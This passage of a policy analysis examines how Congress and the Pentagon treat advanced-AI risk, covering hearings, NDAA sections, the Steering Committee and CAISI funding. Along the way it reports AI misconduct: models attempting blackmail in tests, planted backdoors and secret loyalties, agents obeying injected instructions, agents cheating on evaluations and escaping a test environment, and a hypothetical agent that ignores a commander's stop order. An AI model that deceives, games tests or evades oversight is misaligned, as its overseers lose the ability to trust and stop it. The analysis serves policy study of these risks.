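Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later introduced the Kill Switch Act with Lieu, asked Beall what red line "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross. Beall gave one that applied to everyone, saying that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors. Clark had just said, similarly, that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design the next one. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line, and then said, "We have to win this race".

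Clark also asked Congress to pay for more testing at CAISI, including tests for behavior like the blackmail. This was the closest the hearing came to a request for alignment money. But when Moran asked him what the country most needed to do to win, he named electric power first, computing second, and government work on standards and safety third.

The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. In *The US Must Win the AI Race*, released the same week, the committee instead described it as a hearing about the Chinese Communist Party's AI development and America's technological future. Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat who had attended, said the next year that it had shown the stakes of competition with China, according to a transcript from his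 office.

### The Senate hearing of March 2025

Three months before the House hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee met to discuss how the military could use AI in cyber operations. The only senators who attended were Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the Republican chairman, and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, the senior Democrat.

In the transcript *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the first witness, Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, listed five hard problems that AGI would pose for national security. Four concern what people and governments would do: a country winning a war with a sudden cyber weapon, a shift in the military balance, amateurs building weapons with AGI's help, and countries stumbling into conflict while racing each other. In the remaining one, an AGI breaks "out of the box" and acts across cyberspace with "agency beyond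 human control".

Rounds told Mitre, "We can't slow down", because competitors would pull ahead, and asked how to keep the dangers in view at the same time. Mitre wanted the government to understand the technology, look for military uses and plan for emergencies. His first example of an emergency was "a loss of control scenario". Rounds thanked him and turned to how continuing resolutions harm AI investment, and then to the military's unused data.

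An emergency plan is useful and fairly inexpensive but covers only what officials would do after a system escaped. Loss of control came up once more when Rounds asked how much human oversight automated weapons need. Mitre said weapons that act against human intentions might need kill switches. Rosen replied that if no human is in the loop, the two sides might as well fight in a video game and save lives, and then asked about data centers' energy use.

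In March a witness had to bring up loss of control, but in June several members raised it themselves, perhaps partly because Anthropic had published the blackmail tests in between.

### Planted goals and goals nobody planted

A model that a spy has altered to secretly serve Beijing is misaligned, because it does not do what its developers and users intend. This gives Congress a way to fund alignment research, which it does not readily support, as part of counterespionage, which it does.

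Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take that approach in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which gives it hidden aims. The crudest form of subversion is a political slant, which testers can find by asking enough questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. The worst form is a "secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for a hidden master in all sorts of situations without any trigger. They thought current models were not yet capable of this but might be soon. Their list of likely attackers includes hostile states, insiders, terrorists, and misaligned AI agents that might tamper with the training of their successors.

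Suppose a federal agency uses a coding model that sometimes leaves a weak password check in the software it writes. Chinese intelligence may have planted bad examples in the model's training data, or the developer may have rewarded the model for finishing quickly, and it learned to skip the check to save time. The agency would see the same bad code either way, but the four defenses that Banerjee and Aarne recommend do not work equally well in both cases.

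| Defense | If a spy planted the behavior | If nobody planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the training systems | Can keep the spy out | Helps only if an earlier model is doing the tampering |
| Checking the training data | Can find the planted examples | Finds no planted examples, though it may offer clues |
| Examining the finished model | Useful | Useful |
| Monitoring and restricting the model in use | Useful | Useful |

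The government has already paid for research on planted behavior. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the spy agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran the TrojAI program to detect backdoors. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that tells soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The program's stated target was "intentional, malicious attacks" (IARPA's *TrojAI*, 2024), but its researchers also reported how common "natural" Trojans are, meaning triggers that nobody planted (Reese, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

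Alignment researchers also plant hidden goals in models to test whether auditors can find them. In one such exercise, described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest*, the auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors can only do the same. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that planted loyalties are easier to detect when auditors know who would benefit, and that checking the training data works best.

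*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty serves a specific party, so defenders could start with a short list of suspects, such as Beijing, Moscow and the developer's own chief executive. The chief executive is a reasonable suspect, since one deployed frontier model already consulted a particular individual's views before answering some political questions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that different companies' models are unlikely to share a master, so one model can check another. Neither advantage carries over to a goal that nobody planted. There is no culprit to look for, and checking one model against another is less reassuring if several companies train their models in similar ways and all end up with the same fault.

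*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the unplanted case an "agentic insider threat" that "requires no external adversary". It also claims that no test before release can detect such a threat, but this is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly whenever someone tests it. Real models often misbehave during tests, as the blackmail tests showed.

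An agency whose job is to stop foreign sabotage has good reason to fund better ways of examining and monitoring models, which alignment researchers could also use. It has much less reason to fund research on why a model learned to cut corners from its reward. Banerjee and Aarne recommended that agencies such as DARPA and IARPA hire three program managers to work on detecting subversion, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models in use. The control program would be the most useful against goals that nobody planted, because control limits what a model can do even when nobody knows who or what corrupted it.

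The Pentagon also has a reliability standard that applies whether or not it suspects interference by China or another adversary. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats scheming as a reliability problem, because a Defense Department testing guide describes a reliable system as one that will "dependably do well what it is designed to do", and a scheming model will not.

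### The argument about pausing

The race with China is also a reason members give for not slowing AI development. At the September 2026 hearing on rogue AI, Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Liu reported both remarks. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

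1. Safeguards strong enough to matter would slow American developers.
2. China would not slow down in return.
3. China would then overtake the United States.
4. This would be worse than the risks of going ahead at full speed.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, had raised the first premise at the June 2025 hearing, when he said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values". Clark disagreed and compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have seat belts and airbags. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, said that putting too much weight on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Clark's comparison is limited, because seat belts protect the person who pays for them, while a runaway AI system could hurt people who never bought it. The premise is plausible for licenses and very plausible for a pause. It is weak for research, since a grant to study why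 models deceive people doesn't delay any product, though it may pay for scientists whom companies also want to hire.

Senator Ruben Gallego challenged the second premise, asking why a country that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so tightly. The Communist Party does have strong reasons to want AI that obeys it, but it may not know how to build such AI, and China could restrict what its companies release while still doing research at full speed. Clark had testified that DeepSeek's only safety work was testing its models for agreement with Party doctrine. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was discussing the risks as the committee was. That seems too strong, since researchers from Alibaba and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026),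 although their participation is weak evidence of Beijing's policy.

Ernst's remark also applies only to a unilateral pause, not to the kind of deal Beall had in mind, in which both countries would accept limits and be able to check that the other keeps them. Such a deal would be hard to verify, and Mahnken thought that even basic international norms were a long way off.

Mahmood's testimony gives some reason to doubt the third premise. He put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and said that all Chinese organizations together owned about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. The gap may have narrowed since. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, using a different measure, put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public closed ones. But if Chinese companies keep up largely by distilling American models, as Mahmood argued,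 slower American progress would also give them less to copy. They could catch up by copying, but they would have to innovate on their own to get ahead. A lead of a few months could therefore leave time for several weeks of testing, though probably not for a pause of several years. Beall added that what matters is the two countries' relative speed, so the United States could take more care if it also slowed China, for instance by stopping chip smuggling.

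The fourth premise is the hardest to assess. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the June hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. This assumes that the country could control its system. Hurrying is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from China getting there first by more than it raises the expected harm from losing control. No witness at the June hearing estimated how much hurrying would change the probability of either outcome, or how harmful either would be. Someone who thinks hurrying adds almost no risk of losing control should want to hurry, but finding out whether that is true takes the kind of testing that Beall and Clark were asking for.

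Near the end of the June hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of its systems, with global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". If so, an American pause would not protect Americans from a Chinese accident, which supports Ernst's side. That risk would also give the United States a reason to want Chinese developers to have good safety methods. Tokuda had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

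## What the defense bills say about advanced AI

The Risk Evaluation Act, the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are still bills. Congress has come closest to legislating on loss of control in one clause of the fiscal year 2026 NDAA, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The clause requires senior Pentagon officials to assess, among other things, people's ability to override advanced AI.

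The clause is a small part of a long law. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted 37 sections related to AI in its *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Basumallik and colleagues counted nearly two dozen, probably because they set a higher bar for what makes a section about AI. Some of the 37 deal with biological data, drone suppliers or the use of AI at embassies. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, but just over two years to assess the major AI systems it uses.

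### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 started as a separate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced four months after chairing a March 2025 hearing on the military's use of AI in cyber operations. The bill would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The House and Senate defense bills each had a version of the idea, and negotiators merged the two, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

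The enacted text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), puts 13 officials on the committee. The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense (the Pentagon's second-in-command) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The under secretary for policy, who helps decide whether the Pentagon may develop an autonomous weapon, is not a named member, though the defense secretary can add representatives of any office.

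Congress kept the members and deadlines Rounds had proposed but changed the name and several duties. It also dropped his definition of AGI, which covered systems that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". As Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out, the law uses the term four times without defining it. A year earlier, in 2024, the Senate working group had wanted a definition of AGI before Congress made policy on it.

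The omission may not matter much, because the committee's main duty is to write a policy for any AI system "more advanced than any existing" one, even if that system doesn't meet any definition of AGI. It is less clear whether "existing" refers to December 2025, when the law passed, or to when the committee does its work. If it refers to December 2025, the committee could spend its time on models that companies have since released.

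Rounds's bill asked only for "ethical and policy guardrails". Congress added technical ones, meant to keep "appropriate human decision making" in place and prevent misuse, but only "to the extent practical". The committee's strategy must also assess how advanced AI might affect commanders, and Congress added a clause that includes effects related to "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence".

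Suppose an AI agent schedules fuel convoys for an Army command, and its developers rewarded it for on-time deliveries. The commander orders it to stop because of a threat on the road, but it keeps sending trucks through an account that nobody closed. The committee could comply with the clause by writing that commanders have the authority to halt such agents and that the software has an off switch. Section 1535 does not require anyone to test whether the agent stops when the switch is used, or to fund research on why it might not.

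Two of the committee's six duties are only about adversaries. It must assess how other countries might use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop defenses against that use. The other four cover the policy on future systems, forecasts of the technology, its effects on military operations, and the strategy that contains the override clause.

The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. Since the committee has no dedicated staff or budget, Basumallik and colleagues worried that its members, who already have demanding jobs, would hand the work to subordinates with less authority. They calculated that it might meet only three or four times before the report was due. The committee will then continue until December 31, 2027, with no further report to write.

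The report could still lead to funding, because the strategy has to cover the money, people and infrastructure that AI will need, and the Pentagon's comptroller is on the committee. Rounds had wanted the committee to also consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees for adopting AGI.

The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it failed to act. The January report may be the public's first look at the committee's work.

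On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. He suggested six areas of focus, including China's progress, secret Chinese data centers, and the ways China might sabotage American AI development (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). None of the six is about whether American commanders could override their own systems.

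Banks asked about AI that improves itself, which Mark Beall and Jack Clark had described to the House in June 2025 as a danger to everyone. He wanted to know whether it could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other" and how the United States would detect a Chinese attempt. These are reasonable questions for a defense committee, but they assume that whoever has the lead also controls the AI.

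### What the other sections require

The table lists six other sections of the law that could affect research on advanced AI, along with section 1535 for comparison. The last column sorts the sections by the kind of problem Congress had in mind: cybersecurity, espionage, reliability (whether a system does its job properly) or control (whether people can correct or stop it).

| Section | Risk named | Duty | Deadline | Money | Kind |
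|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | None | The defense secretary may fund AI research institutes at universities and military colleges | None | Allows five-year grants but sets no sum | Reliability, at most |
| 1512 | Tampering, data leaks, jailbreaks, copying of models, supply chain attacks | Write an AI security policy for the whole department and review current practices | Policy by June 16, 2026; report by August 31, 2026 | None | Cybersecurity |
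| 1513 | Theft, insiders, data poisoning, tampering | Write a security framework and apply it to contractors | Progress update by June 16, 2026 | None | Cybersecurity and espionage |
| 1533 | None specific | Write standards for assessing AI models, then assess major systems | Standards by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 | None | Reliability |
| 1535 | Misuse, adversaries' AI, less human oversight | Set up the steering committee and report on its findings | Report by January 31, 2027 | None | Control, in one clause |
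| 6601 | Theft or sabotage by hostile states | The National Security Agency writes guidance | None | None, though the agency may provide computing power | Espionage |
| 6603 | None specific | The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer sets standards for testing models | None | None | Reliability |

Congress was most specific about security. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists seven threats, including hidden instructions that trick a model and attacks through the files that store the model. The section also requires standards for testing and monitoring AI systems, with the stated purpose of protecting them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

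Section 1513 comes closest to recognizing that very capable models are a special problem. In ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Pentagon to give priority to the most highly capable systems and to require protection for them similar to that of its most sensitive computers, because these systems "may be of highest interest to cyber threat actors". The section treats capable models as targets for theft and doesn't address what they might do with their abilities. Its rules also cover software for evaluating whether a model is trustworthy, which contractors would have to protect from theft, but neither Section 1512 nor Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to have any such software.

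An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee put the section on AI security under the heading "Artificial Intelligence". The Congressional Research Service's summary of the final law lists it, as section 1512, under cybersecurity. The heading doesn't change legal duties, but the move is a small example of Congress treating an AI problem as a cybersecurity problem.

Section 1533 has the firmest schedule. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, that must write one set of standards for assessing AI models and match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the model's intended use. The Pentagon may also accept assessments by other agencies, possibly including the government's AI testing office.

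The duty to assess existing systems applies only to "major" ones, which must have at least 500 users a year. It also excludes undeployed systems in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues noted that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. For example, 40 specialists might use an AI agent to plan cyberattacks. Section 1533 wouldn't require the Pentagon to assess that agent, but it would require an assessment of an AI tool that thousands of employees use for sensitive personnel records. The exclusion for testing, like the one in the Kill Switch Act, could miss incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which started in a test.

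Both intelligence sections set looser requirements. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the National Security Agency may, but need not, work with others on "model safety and security" while it writes its guidance. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* lists nine qualities that testing standards should cover, including safety and trustworthiness. Its examples of model tasks are translating text and recognizing objects.

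### Could these sections support work on misalignment?

Apollo Research, the testing group that Marius Hobbhahn runs, thought all seven provisions could. It published *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* on December 12, 2025, after the House had passed the bill but before the Senate had. Apollo evaluates models for scheming, so it would benefit if the Pentagon agreed. It proposed, for instance, that the Pentagon include scheming tests in its normal procurement testing and compare the results with failure rates that officials had fixed in advance.

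Whether Apollo is right depends on what "could" means. A section might give officials who want to study misalignment enough legal authority to do so, or it might require even reluctant officials to study it.

Section 224 allows research on misaligned AI but doesn't require it. Apollo suggested that the new institutes could study threats from misaligned models and build "honey pots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave while testers watch. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025), an institute may run testbeds for evaluating AI before deployment, do research on national security problems, and do anything else the defense secretary approves. But the section says only that the secretary "may" set up institutes, so he doesn't have to set up any. In 2026 Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican,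 proposed requiring a report on the Pentagon's plan to establish one, according to a list of amendments from the House Armed Services Committee.

On sections 1512 and 1513, Apollo argued that a spy or a disloyal employee could make a model misaligned, for example by poisoning its training data, and that this could lead to loss of control. This argument fits the wording of both sections well, but it doesn't cover a model that learned to cheat without tampering. The monitoring that section 1512 requires might catch such a model anyway, but an official who watched only for tampering would still have done what Congress asked.

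Section 1533 is Apollo's strongest case, and its text supports that case more than Apollo noticed. The standards must include "compliance with ethical principles regarding the use of artificial intelligence models". One of the Pentagon's existing AI principles is governability, which Apollo described as the ability to disengage or deactivate a model that shows unintended behavior. Apollo connected governability to sections 1535, 6601 and 6603, but not to section 1533. If the team adopted that principle, every major AI system would need some evidence by January 2028 that people could turn it off. But section 1533 doesn't name the Pentagon's principles, so the team could choose others or check compliance with a form.

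Apollo reads too much into section 6601. The guidance it requires is about theft and sabotage by other countries, and the agency could ignore model safety without breaking the law. Section 6603 does require tests of safety and trustworthiness, but an official could reasonably take that to mean that a translation program shouldn't mistranslate a threat. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* discusses section 6603 as a response to inaccurate models that might misidentify innocent people as security threats.

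Other readers classified the steering committee differently. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* put it under "Government Efficiency and Readiness". The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the policy on AGI under "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption", next to a measure on sandboxes where employees can try out AI tools. Given that purpose, Congress was mainly thinking of sandboxes as a way to train staff rather than to contain an agent that tries to escape.

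Apollo was right that the law leaves room for work on misalignment. Officials could do it without a new law. They could also leave it out and still comply with every section, as long as the steering committee's report discusses override. Whether the work gets done will depend mostly on what the department's leaders want.

### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth made his own preference for speed clear in his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, which came 22 days after the law was signed. In it he accepts "imperfect alignment" in exchange for moving fast, and the memo also contains the phrase "speed wins", as Basumallik and colleagues note.

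For many uses this is sensible. If a model that summarizes maintenance reports is occasionally wrong, a mechanic will notice, and waiting two years for a perfect model would waste a lot of time. But when an agent can issue orders or change records, its mistakes may be harmful and hard to undo. Section 1533 allows for this difference by tying the depth of an assessment to the risk of the use, while the memo makes one comparison for the whole department.

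In section 1513, Congress had told the secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefits of better security. Basumallik and colleagues thought Hegseth's memo showed that the department was likely to favor speed, and that Congress might have to be "dogged" in checking that it did the weighing properly. The memo can't cancel a legal duty, but Congress gave him no formula for the weighing, so a secretary who has already decided that speed matters more could comply with a short paragraph. The weighing also covers only physical security and cybersecurity, so even a secretary who took it seriously would not have to consider the risks of misalignment.

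The White House also pushed for speed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review their buying procedures and ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". That period ended in early October, about eight months before the Pentagon's standards for assessing AI models are due.

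The same memorandum called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Read literally, this is a demand for control, but it may have been aimed at models that refuse orders. A few months earlier the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms, and in April Representative John McGuire had worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to allow lethal action. A system that obeys every order would satisfy McGuire, but alignment researchers would also want to know whether it pursued goals that nobody had ordered.

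### The bills for fiscal year 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 in June (E&E News, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). The Senate committee reported its own bill on June 15 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed H.R. 8800, but the Senate bill had not advanced beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House's documents but no compromise with the Senate, so there appears to be no final bill yet.

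Both chambers want to change the rules for autonomous weapons. The current rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that Congress has never written into law. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then act without manual control. Senior officials normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before anyone uses it. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the 2026 law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. The deputy secretary also co-chairs the steering committee and so will sign the report on human override.

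The House committee's bill would give the Pentagon a year to update the policy, though the president's June memorandum already required an update within 90 days. The new policy would need procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would also extend the directive to AI that helps plan missions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". It would matter because AI used in planning can choose targets even if it doesn't fire weapons.

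Basumallik and colleagues described the Senate committee's bill as a much more detailed set of rules with a minimum standard that the Pentagon would have to meet. The bill keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment but doesn't directly address waivers, so it's unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

Both approaches make it clearer who has the authority to stop a weapon, which is useful partly because it discourages commanders from blaming the machine. But if a swarm of drones stops responding to its operator, an investigator can identify the officer responsible for terminating the attack, while the officer still can't terminate it. The ability to stop a weapon depends on engineering and testing.

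The House Armed Services subcommittee that handles cyber and technology also proposed an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program". Its draft puts the program under cybersecurity, while a framework for the rapid deployment of AI models and the update to the autonomous weapons policy are both in a subtitle on information technology and AI. A vulnerability is usually a flaw that an attacker can exploit, but an incident could be broader. If it includes cases where an AI agent exceeded its orders with no attacker involved, the program could produce a count of small losses of control inside the Pentagon, which is the kind of evidence that skeptics ask for. Those cases could go unrecorded if it includes only security breaches.

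The Senate Intelligence Committee's separate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section headed "Research on use of artificial intelligence relating to inadvertent escalation". Escalation is inadvertent when a crisis worsens without either side meaning it to. So the committee was willing to propose research on a danger that nobody intends, in a setting where the likely victims and the responsible agencies are familiar. Another section would have the agencies study how adversarial AI systems interact with their own.

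### Two amendments from North Carolina

Two House members from North Carolina offered amendments that dealt with advanced AI more directly. The 17-page *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), by Republican Pat Harrigan, would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. Section 1535 does not define AGI, but Harrigan's amendment defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, including cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement.

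Harrigan wanted the Pentagon to sort AGI into tiers by ability. His list includes help with weapons of mass destruction, but also "model autonomy" and "strategic deception". The department would run war games about AGI crises and plan responses with AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters. It would also consider drawing on the rules for nuclear weapons secrets to regulate the most dangerous models, and assess whether to build AGI in a secure military project.

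The amendment would require staff working on AGI to have expertise that includes "safety and alignment research", and generals and admirals to learn about "safety, alignment, and control challenges" in their training. This would help, because a department can't commission alignment research sensibly if none of its staff understand it. But the only research program the amendment would create is a classified one on countermeasures against other countries' military AI. An analysis group would also track China's progress full time and keep a database of its military AI programs. The amendment doesn't specify how much funding any of this would get.

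Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, took a simpler approach. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would require the defense secretary to review "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the department's own use of advanced AI, starting with risks related to the systems' autonomy. An AI agent that ignores a commander would belong in this review whether or not China was involved. Harrigan's war games could also cover such an event, but his amendment mostly treats AI as something countries compete over.

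The House Rules Committee set a structured rule for H.R. 8800, so the House could consider Harrigan's and Foushee's amendments only if the committee allowed them. It remains unconfirmed whether either amendment got a vote or became part of the bill the House passed. An amendment included in that bill would still have to survive negotiations with the Senate.

### Paying for the work

None of the seven sections in the 2026 law comes with a sum of money, but the lack of funding hurts some more than others. The Pentagon asked for $15.1 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal year 2026, 4.1 percent more than the year before, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. The people who write an AI security policy under section 1512 can therefore use existing staff, contractors and accounts. The steering committee has to borrow people from other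 offices, and an official who wanted to study why models deceive their users would first have to find an account that allows it. One possibility is DARPA, which funds some AI research.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, from November 2026, recommends almost $1.073 trillion, including about $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request for areas the committee considered critical. Its introduction mentions munitions, drones, missile defense, ships and several other priorities, but not the safety or reliability of AI. The committee may still want to fund such work, because the list is only a summary and appropriators can put instructions on AI testing in the detailed notes on individual programs.

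A $10 million program, the size of the hypothetical one at NIST, would be tiny by the Pentagon's standards, at about one dollar in every 107,000 of the committee's total. Section 224 already authorizes research institutes, so appropriators could fund one with a single line in a spending bill and no new authorizing law. Until the regular defense spending bill passes, though, the current stopgap's ban on new starts would normally keep the Pentagon from opening one.

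## The budget of the federal AI testing center

The defense provisions on advanced AI came without money, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, has had a sum designated for it since 2024, initially under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and several entries in the table are totals for all of NIST.

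| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, since the institute didn't exist yet | Drafted its bill before the institute existed | Drafted its bill before the institute existed | Up to $10 million | Setting up the institute |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | Never passed its bill | Never passed its bill | Previous year's rate, under a full-year stopgap | AI research, standards and testing |
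| 2026 | No program increases; NIST cut to $831.9 million | $1.28 billion for NIST (subcommittee) | $1.605 billion for NIST (committee) | Up to $10 million, out of $1.847 billion for NIST | AI research, standards and testing |
| 2027 | $27 million, up from $11 million | $1.3 billion for NIST (committee) | Committee draft in November | Not settled | Testing models for national security threats |

### The first ten million dollars

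Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The announcement came too late for that year's budget cycle, because the president had sent Congress his request in March and both appropriations committees had drafted their bills by the end of summer.

Congress first intervened on December 14, 2023, when leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to raise concerns about research grants. They included the chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California. They understood that NIST planned to pay outside organizations for AI safety research through the new institute, and they wanted to know how it would choose them. They wrote that the field's findings were often "self-referential" and had not received enough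 criticism from subject experts, and that its researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They expected NIST to hold these grants to the same scientific standards as other federal research.

This objection is different from calling a danger speculative, since a member could think loss of control is likely and still not want NIST to pay for weak papers about it. The criticism had some force in 2023, when alignment researchers published much of their work as blog posts and preprints. But it is at least as good a reason to fund the field carefully as to leave it alone, since agencies usually raise the quality of a young field through expert review of competing proposals. The letter did not ask NIST to avoid the subject, but it warned a new office, before it had a budget, that the committee overseeing it would scrutinize any safety grants.

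In a March 2024 act, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute. Two days after signing it, Biden asked Congress for $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work. Neither chamber voted on the request, and the full-year stopgap funding law for 2025 did not include it.

NIST's AI work was limited by more than a shortage of appropriations in 2025. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51 million in new money for all of its AI work that year, but only $38.2 million in obligations, meaning money it had legally committed to spend. NIST had 81 AI posts and staff time equal to 67 full-time workers. An appropriator could reasonably ask why an agency that had not committed all its new money needed a large increase. The federal hiring freeze of 2025 probably explains part of the gap, and NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by obligating $14 million more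 than its new appropriation.

### "Demonstrable" risks

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, complaining in his announcement that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

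The old institute had a wider mandate, but it included little about loss of control. Its May 2024 strategy had three goals, which were advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safe practices, and supporting other organizations that work on safety. The clearest reference to control was in Biden's order, which defined the powerful models it covered partly by whether they could evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

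Lutnick's text has no equivalent. It directs the center to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. An American model that learned on its own to hide its cheating could do similar harm to its users, but the new mission doesn't direct the center to look for that.

Nothing forbids it either, because the words "such as" leave the list open and Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". Since the Hugging Face break-in, an agent's escape from its test environment counts as demonstrable whether the word means that a risk can be reproduced in a test or that it is already on record. If a risk needed a precedent to count, a chemical attack planned with an AI model's help would have been hard to include in June 2025. Lutnick's three examples fit the culprit test much better, since in each a person uses a model to do harm.

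The tests changed less than the language. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart tested two models before release, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They looked at the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Biology and hacking are on Lutnick's list. Software and AI development is closer to loss of control, because a model that can do AI research might help build its successors.

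In the fall of 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, in its best-known evaluation under its new name. Testers planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models. An agent that an outsider can redirect so easily is poorly controlled, but the outsider is still responsible for the resulting behavior.

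The center's researchers also wrote in December 2025 about agents that cheat on evaluations. They had a practical reason, since a score means little if the agent found the answers instead of solving the problem. Such cheating is also close to the center of the loss-of-control problem, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how their test was scored. CAISI could study it without calling it loss of control, because NIST's ordinary job is to make measurements trustworthy.

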